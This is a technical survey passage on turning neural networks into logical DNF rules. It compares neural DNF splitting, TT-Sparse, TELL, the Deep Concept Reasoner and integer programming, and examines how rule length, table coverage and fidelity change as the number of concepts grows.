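In one example, the concepts a₁ to a₅ have the weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. The magnitudes of the failed literals' weights must total less than 3, half the largest magnitude, so at most one literal of weight ±2 may fail. The node therefore requires ¬a₁ and ¬a₅, plus at least two of ¬a₂, ¬a₃ and a₄. This is an "M of N" rule inside an AND, the pattern that Towell and Shavlik found in networks in 1993.

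No value of the cut-off τ reproduces the node's behaviour. The node is true on 4 of the 32 possible combinations. A cut-off below 2 keeps all five literals, which gives a term that is true on only one of those four, though Baugh and colleagues call this change in behaviour slight. A cut-off between 2 and 6 keeps only ¬a₁ ∧ ¬a₅, which is true on all four but also on four combinations that the node rejects. An extra loss term that pushes weights towards 0 or ±6 makes such nodes less likely, but they remain common.

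### Splitting the nodes

The disentangling method replaces one AND node with several whose weights are all 0 or ±6:

1. Take half of the largest weight, which is 3 in the example.
2. Find the largest sets of literals that can fail together, meaning that their combined weight stays below that number. Here these are ¬a₂ alone, ¬a₃ alone and a₄ alone.
3. For each set, write a term with all the other literals.
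4. Connect the new AND nodes to the OR node that used the original.

The example becomes

(¬a₁ ∧ ¬a₃ ∧ a₄ ∧ ¬a₅) ∨ (¬a₁ ∧ ¬a₂ ∧ a₄ ∧ ¬a₅) ∨ (¬a₁ ∧ ¬a₂ ∧ ¬a₃ ∧ ¬a₅).

The two versions agree on every true/false input. If a new term is true, only the literals it leaves out can fail, and their combined weight is too small to make the original node false. Conversely, if the original node is true, the failed literals fit inside one of the sets from step 2, and the term for that set is true. (If the OR node uses the original with a negative weight, a mirror-image procedure writes terms for the inputs on which the AND node is false.)

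Baugh and colleagues measured how far the F1 score fell when they converted trained networks into rules. The table gives the loss in points on a scale of 100.

| dataset | thresholding | splitting |
|---|---|---|
| mushrooms | 31.6 | 2.9 |
| budding yeast | 15.9 | 0.7 |
| fission yeast | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| cars | 12.2 | 2.7 |
| flower development | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Monk puzzle | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| breast cancer | 5.0 | 0.3 |
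| mammalian cell cycle | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| forest cover | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| diabetes survey | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The average loss falls from 10.6 points to 1.6. The yeast, flower and cell-cycle datasets come from models of gene regulation with known true rules, and the networks scored a perfect 100 on them before conversion. Forest cover is the exception. Its true/false inputs come from another neural network that produces intermediate values, and the proof covers only inputs of exactly −1 or 1.

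The same limitation causes most of the remaining loss elsewhere. The method splits only AND nodes and still thresholds the OR layer, whose inputs are the graded outputs of the AND nodes. In one of Baugh and colleagues' examples, an OR node receives −0.52 and 0.54 and gives a positive output, but its output would be negative if those inputs were rounded to −1 and 1. They also tried splitting OR nodes, but this worked worse than thresholding them.

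The resulting rule sets are much smaller than the decision trees in the comparison. On the diabetes survey they averaged 28 rules, compared with 31,394 branches for a tree with a slightly better F1 score (87.1 against 86.1). Much of this gap arises because the tree was 41 levels deep and apparently had no useful limit on its growth. Its branches also describe both answers, while the rules describe only the positive one. On the mushroom data, an optimal sparse decision tree, which penalises size, had about as many branches (3.4) as the neural DNF model had rules (3.8), but its F1 score was eight points lower.

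### TT-Sparse

TT-Sparse, the model for which Soegeng and colleagues developed soft top-k selection, avoids rounding weights. Each node adds up the weights of its true inputs and a bias, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The extraction procedure tabulates each node's output for every combination of its few inputs, so the table captures the effect of every weight, whatever its size. Quine–McCluskey then reduces the table to a DNF that matches the node exactly, as long as it doesn't treat unobserved rows as don't-cares.

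The idea comes from an earlier model by the same group, which Benamira, Guérand and colleagues describe in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*. Each node in that model had at most nine inputs, so its truth table had at most 512 rows, and it slid along the columns of the dataset like an image filter. A rule could therefore combine only neighbouring columns, a restriction that learned selection removes. In the earlier paper's worked example, the don't-care rows are impossible combinations, not just unobserved ones, such as being born in both the United States and the United Kingdom.

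The nodes don't give the final answer. A linear layer multiplies each node's output by a weight, adds weighted original features and a constant, and turns the total into a probability with a sigmoid. Soegeng and colleagues print a complete model for heart disease:

| rule | weight |
|---|---|
| non-anginal chest pain | −0.83 |
| chest pain during exercise | 0.97 |
| flat ST slope on the electrocardiogram | 1.13 |
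| a DNF about chest pain, cholesterol and ST depression | 1.40 |
| a DNF about heart rate, ST depression, chest pain and cholesterol | −1.03 |
| constant | −1.04 |

A patient with exercise pain and a flat slope, for whom the other rules are false, gets a total of 0.97 + 1.13 − 1.04 = 1.06, which corresponds to a probability of 74%. If the patient also has non-anginal chest pain and nothing else changes, the total drops to 0.23 and the probability to 56%.

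The whole model is thus a weighted sum of DNFs, not a single DNF. The heart model could be written as a single formula that predicts disease whenever the probability exceeds 50%. That formula needs nine terms, each combining three of the five rules or their negations, because almost any two of the five can be unfavourable without changing the answer. Substituting the two longer rules into those terms would make it even longer. The weighted version is shorter, but readers have to do arithmetic, and a true rule no longer guarantees any particular answer. The printed model for iris flowers also includes plain measurements such as petal length in the sum, and only one of its five components is a logical combination.

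In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to tell from a finished tic-tac-toe board whether × has won. Their network, made only of AND and OR nodes, recovered the rules of the game exactly. The other, which had logical nodes and a linear output layer, spread the same knowledge over many partial rules, showing how a weighted output can obscure the underlying rules. Each AND node in their network multiplies factors of the form 1 − A_j(1 − c_j), where c_j is the concept score and A_j is the estimated probability that the concept is necessary. The factor is 1 when A_j is 0, so the concept has no effect, and it is c_j when A_j is 1. These weights also need rounding after training, but they are easier to interpret than the weights of a neural DNF node, whose effect depends on the largest weight in the same node.

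### How TT-Sparse performs

Soegeng and colleagues tested TT-Sparse on 28 datasets, of which 14 were two-class tasks, 7 were multi-class and 7 were regression. They compared it with eight other rule-based models, some of which can't handle every type of task, and with TabM, a strong neural network for tabular data that doesn't produce rules. On the two-class tasks, TT-Sparse had an average rank of 1.53 among the rule-based models, ahead of RuleFit at 3.07. These averages are consistent with 15 datasets, although the table lists 14. TT-Sparse ranked first on all seven multi-class tasks. RuleFit did slightly better in regression, with an average rank of 1.43 against 1.71 for TT-Sparse.

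The comparison with TabM varies much more. Scores in the table are AUC, except for the last two rows, which give R².

| dataset | TT-Sparse | TabM |
|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 0.931 | 0.924 |
| diabetes | 0.821 | 0.796 |
| income | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| electricity | 0.882 | 0.967 |
| forest cover | 0.855 | 0.980 |
| bike rentals | 0.696 | 0.955 |
| crime rates | 0.365 | 0.651 |

The heart disease and diabetes datasets have fewer than a thousand rows each, and simple models have an advantage when data are scarce. TabM is usually well ahead on datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of rows, such as electricity and forest cover. On crime rates, RuleFit also reaches 0.654, so using rules does not in itself prevent a model from reaching that score.

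AUC measures ranking, so it favors a weighted sum, which can produce many different scores, over a single DNF, which produces only two. A single DNF's AUC is the average of its accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative ones. The results don't show that TT-Sparse would beat a single DNF at giving yes/no answers. All of the paper's authors disclose that they are affiliated with Implicant, a company that deploys TT-Sparse commercially. Tests by an independent group would make the paper's rankings more convincing.

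A node that compares a weighted sum with a cut-off can represent only 104 of the 256 possible functions of three true/false inputs, or 40.6%. It can't represent the staircase lamp's XOR, however many inputs it has. The linear layer can produce XOR by combining two nodes. If "a or b" has a weight of 1 and "a and b" has a weight of −1, their sum is 1 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise.

Soegeng and colleagues also built a more flexible node with a hidden layer, which fitted all 256 functions, but the simple node scored higher on 24 of 27 real datasets. They conclude that the restriction acts as useful regularisation. The flexible node may also be harder to train, and their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

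### TELL

Ragno and colleagues, who object that a truth table compiled after training may not match the network, propose a layer called TELL (transparent explainable logic layer). It applies a sigmoid to Σ w_i x_i + b, where no weight may be negative. Making another input true can then never lower the output. The formula consists of the smallest sets of inputs whose weights add up to more than −b. AIhub's *TELL* (2025), an article by one of the researchers, gives an example with weights 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5. The first input is enough by itself, and the other two are enough together, so the rule is

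x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃).

To allow negated literals, the layer receives a second copy of each input, 1 − x_i.

Ragno and colleagues tested TELL on the four datasets that Barbiero and colleagues used in 2021. Its fidelity was 96.2% on intensive-care records and between 97.6% and 99.98% on the others. The μ network, the best of the Logic Explained Networks in this test, had a fidelity five points lower on the intensive-care records but nearly the same on political regimes and digits. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on all four datasets. On birds described by 768 automatically discovered image features, TELL's accuracy was lower (82.3% against 84.8%), but its fidelity was 95.2%, compared with 75.6% for the μ network.

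Fidelity falls short of 100% partly because each class has its own output. If two outputs exceed 0.5, both formulas are true, but the classifier picks only the class with the larger output. Ragno and colleagues report 100% fidelity when they check each output separately.

The proof that the layer and the formula are equivalent assumes true/false inputs, and the equivalence does not hold in general for graded ones. With the weights above, the input (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) gives 3.6 − 2.5 = 1.1, so the layer outputs true, although every input counts as false and the formula is false. An extra loss term pushes the inputs towards 0 or 1, which makes such cases rarer.

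A single TELL layer, like a TT-Sparse node, can't represent XOR, because adding the copies 1 − x_i still leaves a weighted sum of the original inputs. It can represent the artificial rule on which TELL did well, x₁ combined with either x₂ or x₃. Stacking layers and substituting their formulas into one another removes the restriction but can bring back rounding errors between layers.

### A separate rule for each input

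*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) presents the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a new rule for each class on every input instead of learning a fixed one. Like a concept embedding model, it represents each concept with both a vector and a score. For each class, one small network takes a concept's vector and determines whether the concept should appear plain or negated, and another determines whether it is relevant. The model then evaluates the AND of the relevant literals using the concept scores, not the vectors.

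Suppose a fruit scores 0.9 for "yellow", 0.2 for "round" and 0.7 for "soft", and the networks produce the rule "banana if yellow and not round". The model computes NOT x as 1 − x and AND as the smaller value, so "not round" scores 0.8 and "banana" scores min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8. "Soft" has no effect because the second network marked it as irrelevant.

The method performed best where scores alone were not enough, beating interpretable models by up to about 25% in AUC. In adding two handwritten digits, it reached 97.4% accuracy without being given the rules of addition, while four systems that received those rules scored between 97.2% and 98.0%.

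However, the part of the model that generates the rule is opaque. Two yellow fruits with identical scores can have different vectors, so one may get the rule "yellow and not round" and the other "round and not yellow". The model then classifies the first as a banana but not the second, though no formula over the scores could tell them apart. Each rule correctly describes how the model computed its answer, but not why it used that rule. In the extreme case, the vectors could identify the fruit, and the model could produce a rule that gives the matching answer. Checking the rule against the scores can't detect this form of concept leakage.

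To describe a whole class, Barbiero and colleagues convert the individual rules to true/false form and join them with OR, as in ordinary extraction. In the fruit example, the joined rule would classify both fruits as bananas. They acknowledge that the joined rule may not match the model's reasoning exactly. The method did recover the known rules for XOR and for the digit sums they show, where the concept scores determine the answer.

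### Fitting the formula with integer programming

Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, do without gradual weights. They fix the number of AND nodes, join them to one OR node, and let every connection be either 0 or 1. A general-purpose solver then looks for the connections that minimise

errors + α √(n / k) × (number of literals),

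where n is the number of samples, k is the number of features and α sets the price of a literal. Linear constraints express the logic. For example, an AND node can count as true for a positive sample only if none of its selected literals is false there. A node with no literals would be true for everything, so any spare nodes copy the shortest term, and one can delete the copies afterwards.

The solution is an exact DNF, so it needs no rounding or approximation. On nine standard datasets, the method averaged 99.0% accuracy, compared with 97.5% for a method based on logical satisfiability, 97.3% for a decision tree and 94.3% for RIPPER, a classic rule learner. Time limits ranged from 30 seconds to two hours, and a solver that reaches its limit returns the best formula found so far, which may not be the optimum. Pammer and colleagues report accuracy but not rule length.

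The approach struggled in their test on the Adult income data, which covers more than 48,000 people. After 15 minutes the solver's accuracy was still 76.07%, the same as always predicting the more common answer. After two hours it reached 80.3%. Starting from RIPPER's rules and barring 70% of the connections those rules didn't use raised accuracy to 85.5%, more than a percentage point above RIPPER alone. They set α = 0.06, which makes the penalty for a literal on this dataset roughly equal to the penalty for one misclassified person, so the incentive to find short rules is weak.

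The same program could also extract rules from an existing network. If the network's predictions replaced the true labels, the solver would look for the DNF that best balances fidelity to the network with brevity on the available data. Pammer and colleagues don't try this, but it would remove the need to select concepts first and simplify the formula afterwards.

### Comparing the designs

The first row of the table is the method from the earlier sections, which tabulates a network with no special structure.

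| design | does the formula match the network? | scope | what it can express | training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tabulated network | approximately | a class | any DNF over the selected concepts | gradient descent |
| neural DNF, split | AND nodes exactly on true/false inputs, OR nodes approximately | a class | any DNF, given enough AND nodes | gradient descent, then rounding |
| TT-Sparse | exactly, before don't-care simplification | the whole model, as a weighted sum | threshold functions, added together | gradient descent with a hard selection |
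| TELL, one layer | exactly for each output on true/false inputs | a class | threshold functions only | gradient descent |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | exactly for each graded rule, approximately for a class | one input | one AND per input | gradient descent |
| integer programming | exactly | a class | a DNF with a fixed maximum number of terms | a solver |

No design is best in every column. Integer programming gives the cleanest formula, but it needs finished true/false concepts, so it can't help train the network that detects them. Designs that use gradient descent can pass training signals back to that network, which is useful when concept labels are scarce but can also cause leakage.

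Exactness also depends on when measurements are converted to true/false values. With a tabulated network, the loss from thresholding lowers the rule's fidelity to the network. TT-Sparse and integer programming convert measurements before training, so any loss lowers accuracy instead. Accuracy loss is easier to manage for someone who relies on the rule, because an ordinary test set reveals it and the rule still describes the model that makes the decisions.

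## How cost and rule quality change with the number of concepts

The number of concepts can mean k, the number available, or m, the number that the rule for one class may use. A larger k means more labelling, more outputs for the concept network to learn and more candidates to choose from. Only m determines the size of the truth table. The bird classifier of Barbiero and colleagues has k = 108, but a species whose rule uses four attributes has a table of only 16 rows.

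A larger k makes it harder to choose which concepts a rule should use, since 108 attributes form about 5.4 million different sets of four. But a larger k can also make rules shorter. If each literal rules out half of the remaining species, singling out one species among 200 takes eight literals. An attribute that only ten species share rules out the other 190 in one step, and a longer list of attributes is more likely to include one like that.

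### How much of the table the data fill

A truth table over m concepts has 2^m possible rows. Each sample falls on one row, so N samples fill at most N rows, and the number of minterms can't exceed N however large m is. Tabulating the samples takes little compute because it needs only one line per sample. However, the share of rows with no samples grows with m. With all 108 bird attributes, there are about 3 × 10^32 possible rows and only 11,788 photographs.

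| m | possible rows | most that 11,788 photographs can fill | most that 200 species patterns can fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 256 | 100% | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 20% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 72% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.1% | 0.02% |
| 108 | 3 × 10^32 | practically none | practically none |

The last column applies to the bird labels after the majority vote within each species. Predicted concept scores vary between photographs of the same species, so they can fill more rows.

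These are upper limits. Even if every combination were equally common, chance would leave some rows empty, with an expected share of (1 − 1/2^m)^N. At m = 13 there are more photographs than rows (11,788 against 8,192), but 24% of the rows would still be empty. Real concepts are correlated, so the samples fall in fewer rows. GLGExplainer, which extracts rules from graph networks, used six concepts on 1,000 artificial graphs, or more than 15 graphs for each of its 64 rows. But the formulas that Azzolin and colleagues print for the two classes list only 14 rows in total.

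Empty rows do harm only if new samples land on them. The number of rows that contain exactly one sample, divided by N, estimates how often this will happen, because each of those samples would have landed on an empty row if the table had been built from the others. If 600 of the 11,788 photographs are alone on their rows, about 5% of new photographs from the same source will land on empty rows.

Fidelity on the data used to build the table does not reveal this problem. Adding a concept can split a row but never merge two, so the best fidelity a formula can reach on those data never falls as m grows. It reaches 100% once the network gives the same output for all examples within each row.

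Suppose a network's output depends on a single concept, all m concepts are independent and true half the time, and the table is built from 1,000 samples. As long as the m concepts include the relevant one, an OR of minterms matches the network on all 1,000 samples. On a new sample, it always matches if the network's output is negative, but if the output is positive, it matches only when the sample's row is already in the table. Its expected fidelity on new samples therefore falls from 99% at m = 8 to 81% at m = 10, 61% at m = 12 and 53% at m = 14.

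Simplifying with don't-care rows can fix the problem in this example because the relevant concept alone fits every observed row. It works this well because the true rule is short.

The alternative is to run the network on every combination. At m = 20 this takes about a million runs, which is still practical for a small network. At m = 40 it would take about 10^12 runs.

### The longest formulas and the cost of shortening them

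Parity is the worst case for DNF. It extends the staircase lamp to m switches, and its output is true when an odd number of concepts are true. Changing any one concept changes the output, so a term that left out a concept would be true on both a positive row and a negative one. Every term must therefore include all m concepts and can cover only one row. Half of the 2^m rows are positive, so parity needs 2^(m−1) terms, which is two for the lamp, 32 for six concepts and 512 for ten.

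No function of m concepts needs more than 2^(m−1) terms, because the rows of its truth table form 2^(m−1) pairs that differ only in the first concept, and one term is enough for each pair. An empirical table also never needs more terms than it has distinct positive rows.

Prime implicants, the candidate terms that Quine–McCluskey lists before choosing among them, can be far more numerous. With m concepts, there are 3^m possible terms, because each concept can appear plain, negated or not at all. According to *On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* (2014), the largest number of prime implicants a function can have is between the order of 3^m/m and 3^m/√m.

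The lower figure comes from a function devised by Chandra and Markowsky, which *On the complexity of detecting hazards* (2020) describes. It has m = 3n inputs and is true when at least n of them are true and at least n are false. Each prime implicant consists of n plain concepts and n negated ones, so their number is

C(3n, n) × C(2n, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With n = 1 this is the earlier example of three concepts that are "not all alike", which has six prime implicants. The number rises to 90 at m = 6, 1,680 at m = 9 and 34,650 at m = 12. At m = 15 it is 756,756, or 23 times the number of rows in the table.

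Functions with short formulas avoid this explosion in the number of prime implicants. The 2014 paper also notes that a DNF with t terms has at most 2^t − 1 prime implicants, so a rule that fits in three terms has at most seven, regardless of m. This bound is less useful when there are don't-care rows, because the simplifier then looks for the prime implicants of a different function, which is true on every row except the observed negatives. Simplification then requires the exponential work that tabulation avoids. With 20 concepts and 11,788 samples, for example, Quine–McCluskey would have to merge more than a million don't-care rows.

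A program can avoid listing the missing rows by testing terms against the observed negative rows. It tries deleting each literal in turn and keeps the deletion if the term is still false on every negative row. This takes at most m tests per term and always ends in a prime implicant. However, the result depends on the order of the deletions, and the whole formula may not be the shortest possible.

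Finding the shortest formula means choosing among the prime implicants. *A Canonical Partition of the Primes of Logic Functions* (2013) gives each term a weight, such as its number of literals, and defines the task as finding the set of prime implicants with the lowest total weight whose OR equals the function. The paper gives a condition, met by some functions but not all, under which the task splits into smaller ones, at least one of which has an easily identified solution.

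### Why the smallest set of concepts is hard to find

Gao and colleagues, whose J-Miner builds rules from words read off a language model's internal states, prove that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of concepts that reproduces a classifier's answers on a given dataset. Their proof reduces set cover to this problem. Set cover is the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain every element.

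A set-cover problem can be translated into concepts by making each element a positive sample and each set a concept that is true for exactly the elements it contains. One negative sample is added, for which every concept is false. A rule can classify every sample correctly only if at least one chosen concept is true for each positive sample, since otherwise that sample would look identical to the negative one. The chosen concepts must therefore form a cover. Conversely, joining the concepts of any cover with OR gives a correct rule. A fast method for finding the fewest concepts that allow a correct rule would thus also solve set cover quickly.

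Gao and colleagues state the result for weighted sums and note that it extends to large enough AND/OR trees. The same construction shows that finding the shortest DNF for a table with missing rows is NP-hard. Every term must be false on the negative sample, so every term contains at least one plain concept. Taking one plain concept from each term gives a cover, so the DNF has at least as many terms as the smallest cover has sets. NP-hardness means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, but particular cases may be easy.

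Ranking concepts individually, as J-Miner does, is a sensible shortcut that can miss the best set. In a small example, six patients have a disease and one healthy person has no symptoms. Patients 1, 2 and 3 have a fever, patients 4, 5 and 6 have a cough, and patients 1, 2, 4 and 5 are tired. The rule "fever or cough" is correct for everyone. J-Miner would rank tiredness first, because its trigger-rate gap is 0.67, against 0.5 for each of the others. The top two concepts would then be tiredness and either fever or cough, and joining them with "or" would miss one patient.

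In the cases that Gao and colleagues could check, taking the top-ranked concepts instead of searching for the best set reduced agreement with the classifier only slightly. Their pools contained between 521 and 6,550 candidate concepts, and the largest pool has about 21 million pairs, few enough to search completely. Averaged over six text-classification tasks, weighted sums over the best pair matched the classifier on 82.1% of test texts, compared with 81.1% for the two top-ranked concepts. A complete search for the best 16 concepts in that pool would have to consider about 5 × 10^47 sets.

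Gao and colleagues also used the complete searches to prove that a weighted sum needs at least one concept for detecting spam, two for toxicity and three for formality to reach 90% fidelity on the data used to build it. The proof has to account for rare concepts that J-Miner had discarded, but a concept that is true for less than 3% of texts can change the rule's answer on less than 3% of them. For formality, the best pair reached 89.8%, so the third concept was needed only for the last 0.2 points. These minimums don't hold for new texts. The best pair for toxicity had 90.5% fidelity on the construction data but 86.3% on the test data.

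### Measured run times

In 2021, Barbiero and colleagues timed four methods on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Their times cover both training the model and extracting the rules.

| dataset | k | classes | entropy network | ψ network | decision tree | Bayesian rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 90 | 2 | 23 s | 37 s | 0.06 s | 7 min |
| V-Dem | 82 | 2 | 60 s | 104 s | 0.5 s | 6.3 h |
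| MNIST | 10 | 2 | 138 s | 386 s | 2.7 s | 43 min |
| CUB | 108 | 200 | 172 s | 62 min | 8.1 s | 73.5 h |

The times don't consistently increase with k, the number of concepts. The entropy network took six times as long on MNIST, which has 10 concepts, as on MIMIC-II, which has 90. The numbers of samples, classes and training passes probably matter more (the CUB network trained for 500 passes and the others for 200). Barbiero and colleagues trained a separate ψ network for each class, which explains why these networks took an hour on CUB, or about 19 seconds each, roughly the same as on MIMIC-II.

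Rule lists show no pattern either, since V-Dem took 52 times as long as MIMIC-II although it has slightly fewer concepts. The algorithm begins by collecting every concept and pair of concepts that is true for at least 10% of the samples, so its workload depends on how often concepts occur together as well as on how many there are.

Decision trees were between 21 and nearly 400 times faster than the entropy network, although Barbiero and colleagues describe the network's training time as "only slightly higher". The entropy network was one to three orders of magnitude faster than rule lists, as they report. They claim the same advantage over ψ networks, but these took less than three times as long as the entropy network on every dataset except CUB. The published times combine training and extraction, so they don't show how extraction time alone grows with m.

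For networks whose structure is already a rule, m directly affects the resources needed for training. Soegeng and colleagues compare three ways of representing a node with m true/false inputs. DiffLogicNet, an earlier network of logic gates, learns a probability for each of the 2^(2^m) possible functions of the inputs. A lookup table has 2^m entries. A node in their own model, TT-Sparse, needs only m + 1 numbers once it has selected its inputs: one weight for each input and a bias. At m = 6, the three designs need about 1.8 × 10^19, 64 and 7 numbers, respectively. TT-Sparse needs so few because its nodes can represent only threshold functions.

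TT-Sparse keeps a score for every available concept at every node, so the time and memory needed to select inputs depend on k. In Soegeng and colleagues' benchmark, their soft selection took 4 milliseconds and 3.4 megabytes of memory, while an alternative based on optimal transport took 41 milliseconds and more than a gigabyte.

### How formula length grows in practice

The formulas of trained TT-Sparse nodes average 1.73 literals with two inputs and 19.24 with six. Using don't-care rows in simplification reduces the six-input average to 7.13. Soegeng and colleagues also counted the terms. In the last column below, figures in brackets are for formulas simplified with don't-care rows.

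| inputs per node (m) | terms needed for parity | most terms for a threshold function | average terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.20 (1.14) |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.59 (1.38) |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2.33 (1.74) |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 3.63 (2.22) |
| 6 | 32 | 20 | 5.65 (2.77) |

The limit for threshold functions is lower than for parity because each input can push the output in only one direction. Each prime implicant is therefore a minimal set of favourable inputs that makes the output true, and no such set can contain another. Sperner's theorem limits the number of these sets to C(m, ⌊m/2⌋) for m inputs, where ⌊m/2⌋ is half of m, rounded down. The function "at least 3 of 6" reaches this limit with 20 terms and 60 literals. An average node with six inputs has less than a third as many of each, even without don't-care rows.

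The theoretical bound is on the number of terms, which stays well below it at every size. Soegeng and colleagues write this about the average number of literals instead, but that number slightly exceeds the bound at m = 3 (3.02 against 3) and m = 5 (10.51 against 10).

Each additional input doubles the size of the truth table and multiplies the number of literals by 1.7 to 1.9. Don't-care rows reduce the second factor to about 1.4 or 1.5. A whole model contains several nodes, so its length is the total across them. With don't-care rows, seven average nodes with six inputs reach Soegeng and colleagues' readability limit of 50 literals. Without don't-care rows, three such nodes exceed the limit.

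### What additional concepts add to fidelity

J-Miner measures in the most detail how fidelity changes with the number of concepts. For each of six tasks, Gao and colleagues fitted weighted sums of the top-ranked concepts and of concepts taken in 100 random orders. The random column below shows the average of the six tasks' median results.

| concepts | possible rows | fidelity, top-ranked | fidelity, random order |
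|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 76.7% | 53% |
| 2 | 4 | 81.1% | 55% |
| 4 | 16 | 85.0% | 57% |
| 8 | 256 | 87.1% | 62% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 88.8% | 68% |
| 32 | 4 × 10^9 | 89.9% | 74% |
| 64 | 2 × 10^19 | 91.3% | 80% |

Two well-chosen concepts do better than 64 random ones, so the choice of concepts matters more here than their number. After the first few concepts, doubling the number adds only one or two percentage points on average, but the gain varies widely between tasks. Spam detection reaches 98.0% with four concepts and 98.7% with 64, while sarcasm detection rises from 58.3% with one concept to 82.8% with 64 and may not have levelled off.

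This curve is for weighted sums, and a DNF built from a truth table might not follow it. A weighted sum of 16 concepts has 17 parameters to fit, and it gives an output for every combination of concepts, including those absent from the data. A truth table for 16 concepts has 65,536 rows, one for each combination. Gao and colleagues fitted their rules on at most 2,400 texts per task, which can fill no more than 3.7% of those rows. The simplifier would determine the output for nearly all the others.

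J-Miner's five-literal Boolean rules have an average fidelity of 86.0%, between that of the four-concept and eight-concept weighted sums. Gao and colleagues don't report how the fidelity of Boolean rules changes as the limit on literals rises.

Azzolin and colleagues tested GLGExplainer with different numbers of discovered concepts. Each cell shows fidelity followed by concept purity.

| dataset | 2 concepts | 4 concepts | 6 concepts | 8 concepts |
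|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 93% / 42% | 93% / 73% | 95% / 84% | 95% / 91% |
| Mutagenicity | 83% / 97% | 83% / 99% | 84% / 96% | 79% / 99% |
| Hospital Interaction Network | 88% / 45% | 89% / 80% | 89% / 77% | 88% / 70% |

On BAMultiShapes, purity more than doubles as the number of concepts grows, while fidelity hardly changes. With two concepts, the rules already predict the network's answers well, but each concept mixes different shapes, so a reader could not name it accurately. Someone choosing the number of concepts by fidelity alone would therefore stop at two. On the hospital data, purity falls with more than four concepts, perhaps because the annotations don't match the finer clusters.

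Azzolin and colleagues chose the smallest number of concepts that gave satisfactory fidelity and purity, which they judged to be six, two and four. They don't define "satisfactory". Eight concepts would also have been defensible for BAMultiShapes, since using eight raises purity by seven points, but it would lengthen every minterm from six literals to eight and the full truth table from 64 rows to 256. The figures come from validation data and have no error margins, so differences of one or two points mean little. As in the main GLGExplainer results, fidelity is measured for the imitating network, not the formula.

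### When the number of classes grows

Even when each class has a good rule, the rules can work poorly together. In 2023, Baugh and colleagues trained neural DNF models, whose layers imitate AND and OR, on subsets of the bird data, using the cleaned attribute labels as input instead of images. They scored each photograph 1 if only the correct species' rule was true, ½ if one wrong species' rule was also true, and 0 if the correct rule was false.

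| species | attributes | trained network | after pruning and retraining | extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 48 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 61 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.636 |
| 100 | 82 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.632 |
| 200 | 112 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.225 |

Most of the loss occurs when the procedure rounds each weight to 0 or ±6. Baugh and colleagues conclude that when there are many classes, rounding can't preserve mutual exclusivity, meaning that exactly one class is true.

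Arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose the correct rule is always true and each of the 199 wrong rules is true for 2% of photographs, independently of the others. A photograph then satisfies about four wrong rules on average, and the average score is about 0.25. The rules for individual species could therefore be quite good even though the set is almost useless as a classifier. The 95% formula accuracy that Barbiero and colleagues report on the same birds is an average over separate species, so the two results aren't comparable.

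Experiments on artificial data also suggest that mutually exclusive classes make conversion harder. Conversion lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.226 with 25 mutually exclusive classes, but only from 1.000 to 0.987 with 25 labels that can occur together. The second score is an average F1, however, which is less sensitive to extra labels. Twenty classes is not a general limit, because conversion did far more damage with 25 artificial classes than with 25 bird species. Baugh and colleagues used a single random seed for the bird experiments, so it is uncertain exactly when the rules start to fail.

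On real reports of space-shuttle anomalies, where several labels can apply to one report, converting the neural DNF models to rules again barely reduced performance, but the models performed poorly with many labels. Their F1 score fell from 0.745 with three labels to 0.094 with 22, and the rules extracted from the 22-label model also scored 0.094. An ordinary network of the same size scored 0.545 with 22 labels. The neural DNF model had reached about 0.45 during training, before the growing bias on its nodes reduced its performance.

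FastLAS, an exact search program that looks for the shortest rules consistent with the data, found perfect rules for up to 100 species but ran out of memory at 200. On the shuttle reports, it ran out of memory even with three labels and 59 attributes.

### Choosing m

In practice, one starts with a small m and increases it gradually, extracting a new formula at each step. The main measure is the formula's fidelity on samples not used to select concepts or build the table. It makes sense to stop when adding concepts no longer improves fidelity by more than chance would explain. With 600 test samples and a fidelity of 90%, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so a gain of half a point is weak evidence of improvement.

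If fidelity doesn't improve when concepts are added, it may still improve with more, so one such result is not enough reason to stop adding them. In J-Miner's toxicity task, fidelity was 88.8% with four concepts, 88.5% with eight and 90.5% with 16. The staircase lamp is the extreme case, since a rule using one switch predicts the lamp no better than guessing, while a rule using both is perfect.

Row coverage, the share of held-out samples whose row occurred in the construction data, indicates how far to trust the result. If coverage falls while fidelity rises, the formula depends increasingly on don't-care rows. As a rough starting limit, 2^m should stay below a tenth of the number of samples, which allows ten concepts for 11,788 photographs and seven for 2,400 texts. When concepts are correlated, the samples fill fewer rows, but fewer rows are needed, so measured coverage should override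 this limit.

The number of literals matters because someone has to read the rule, and for discovered concepts, purity is also worth checking. The value of m can differ between classes. After choosing m, one should measure fidelity again on a third set of samples, because the best of several scores tends to overestimate fidelity.

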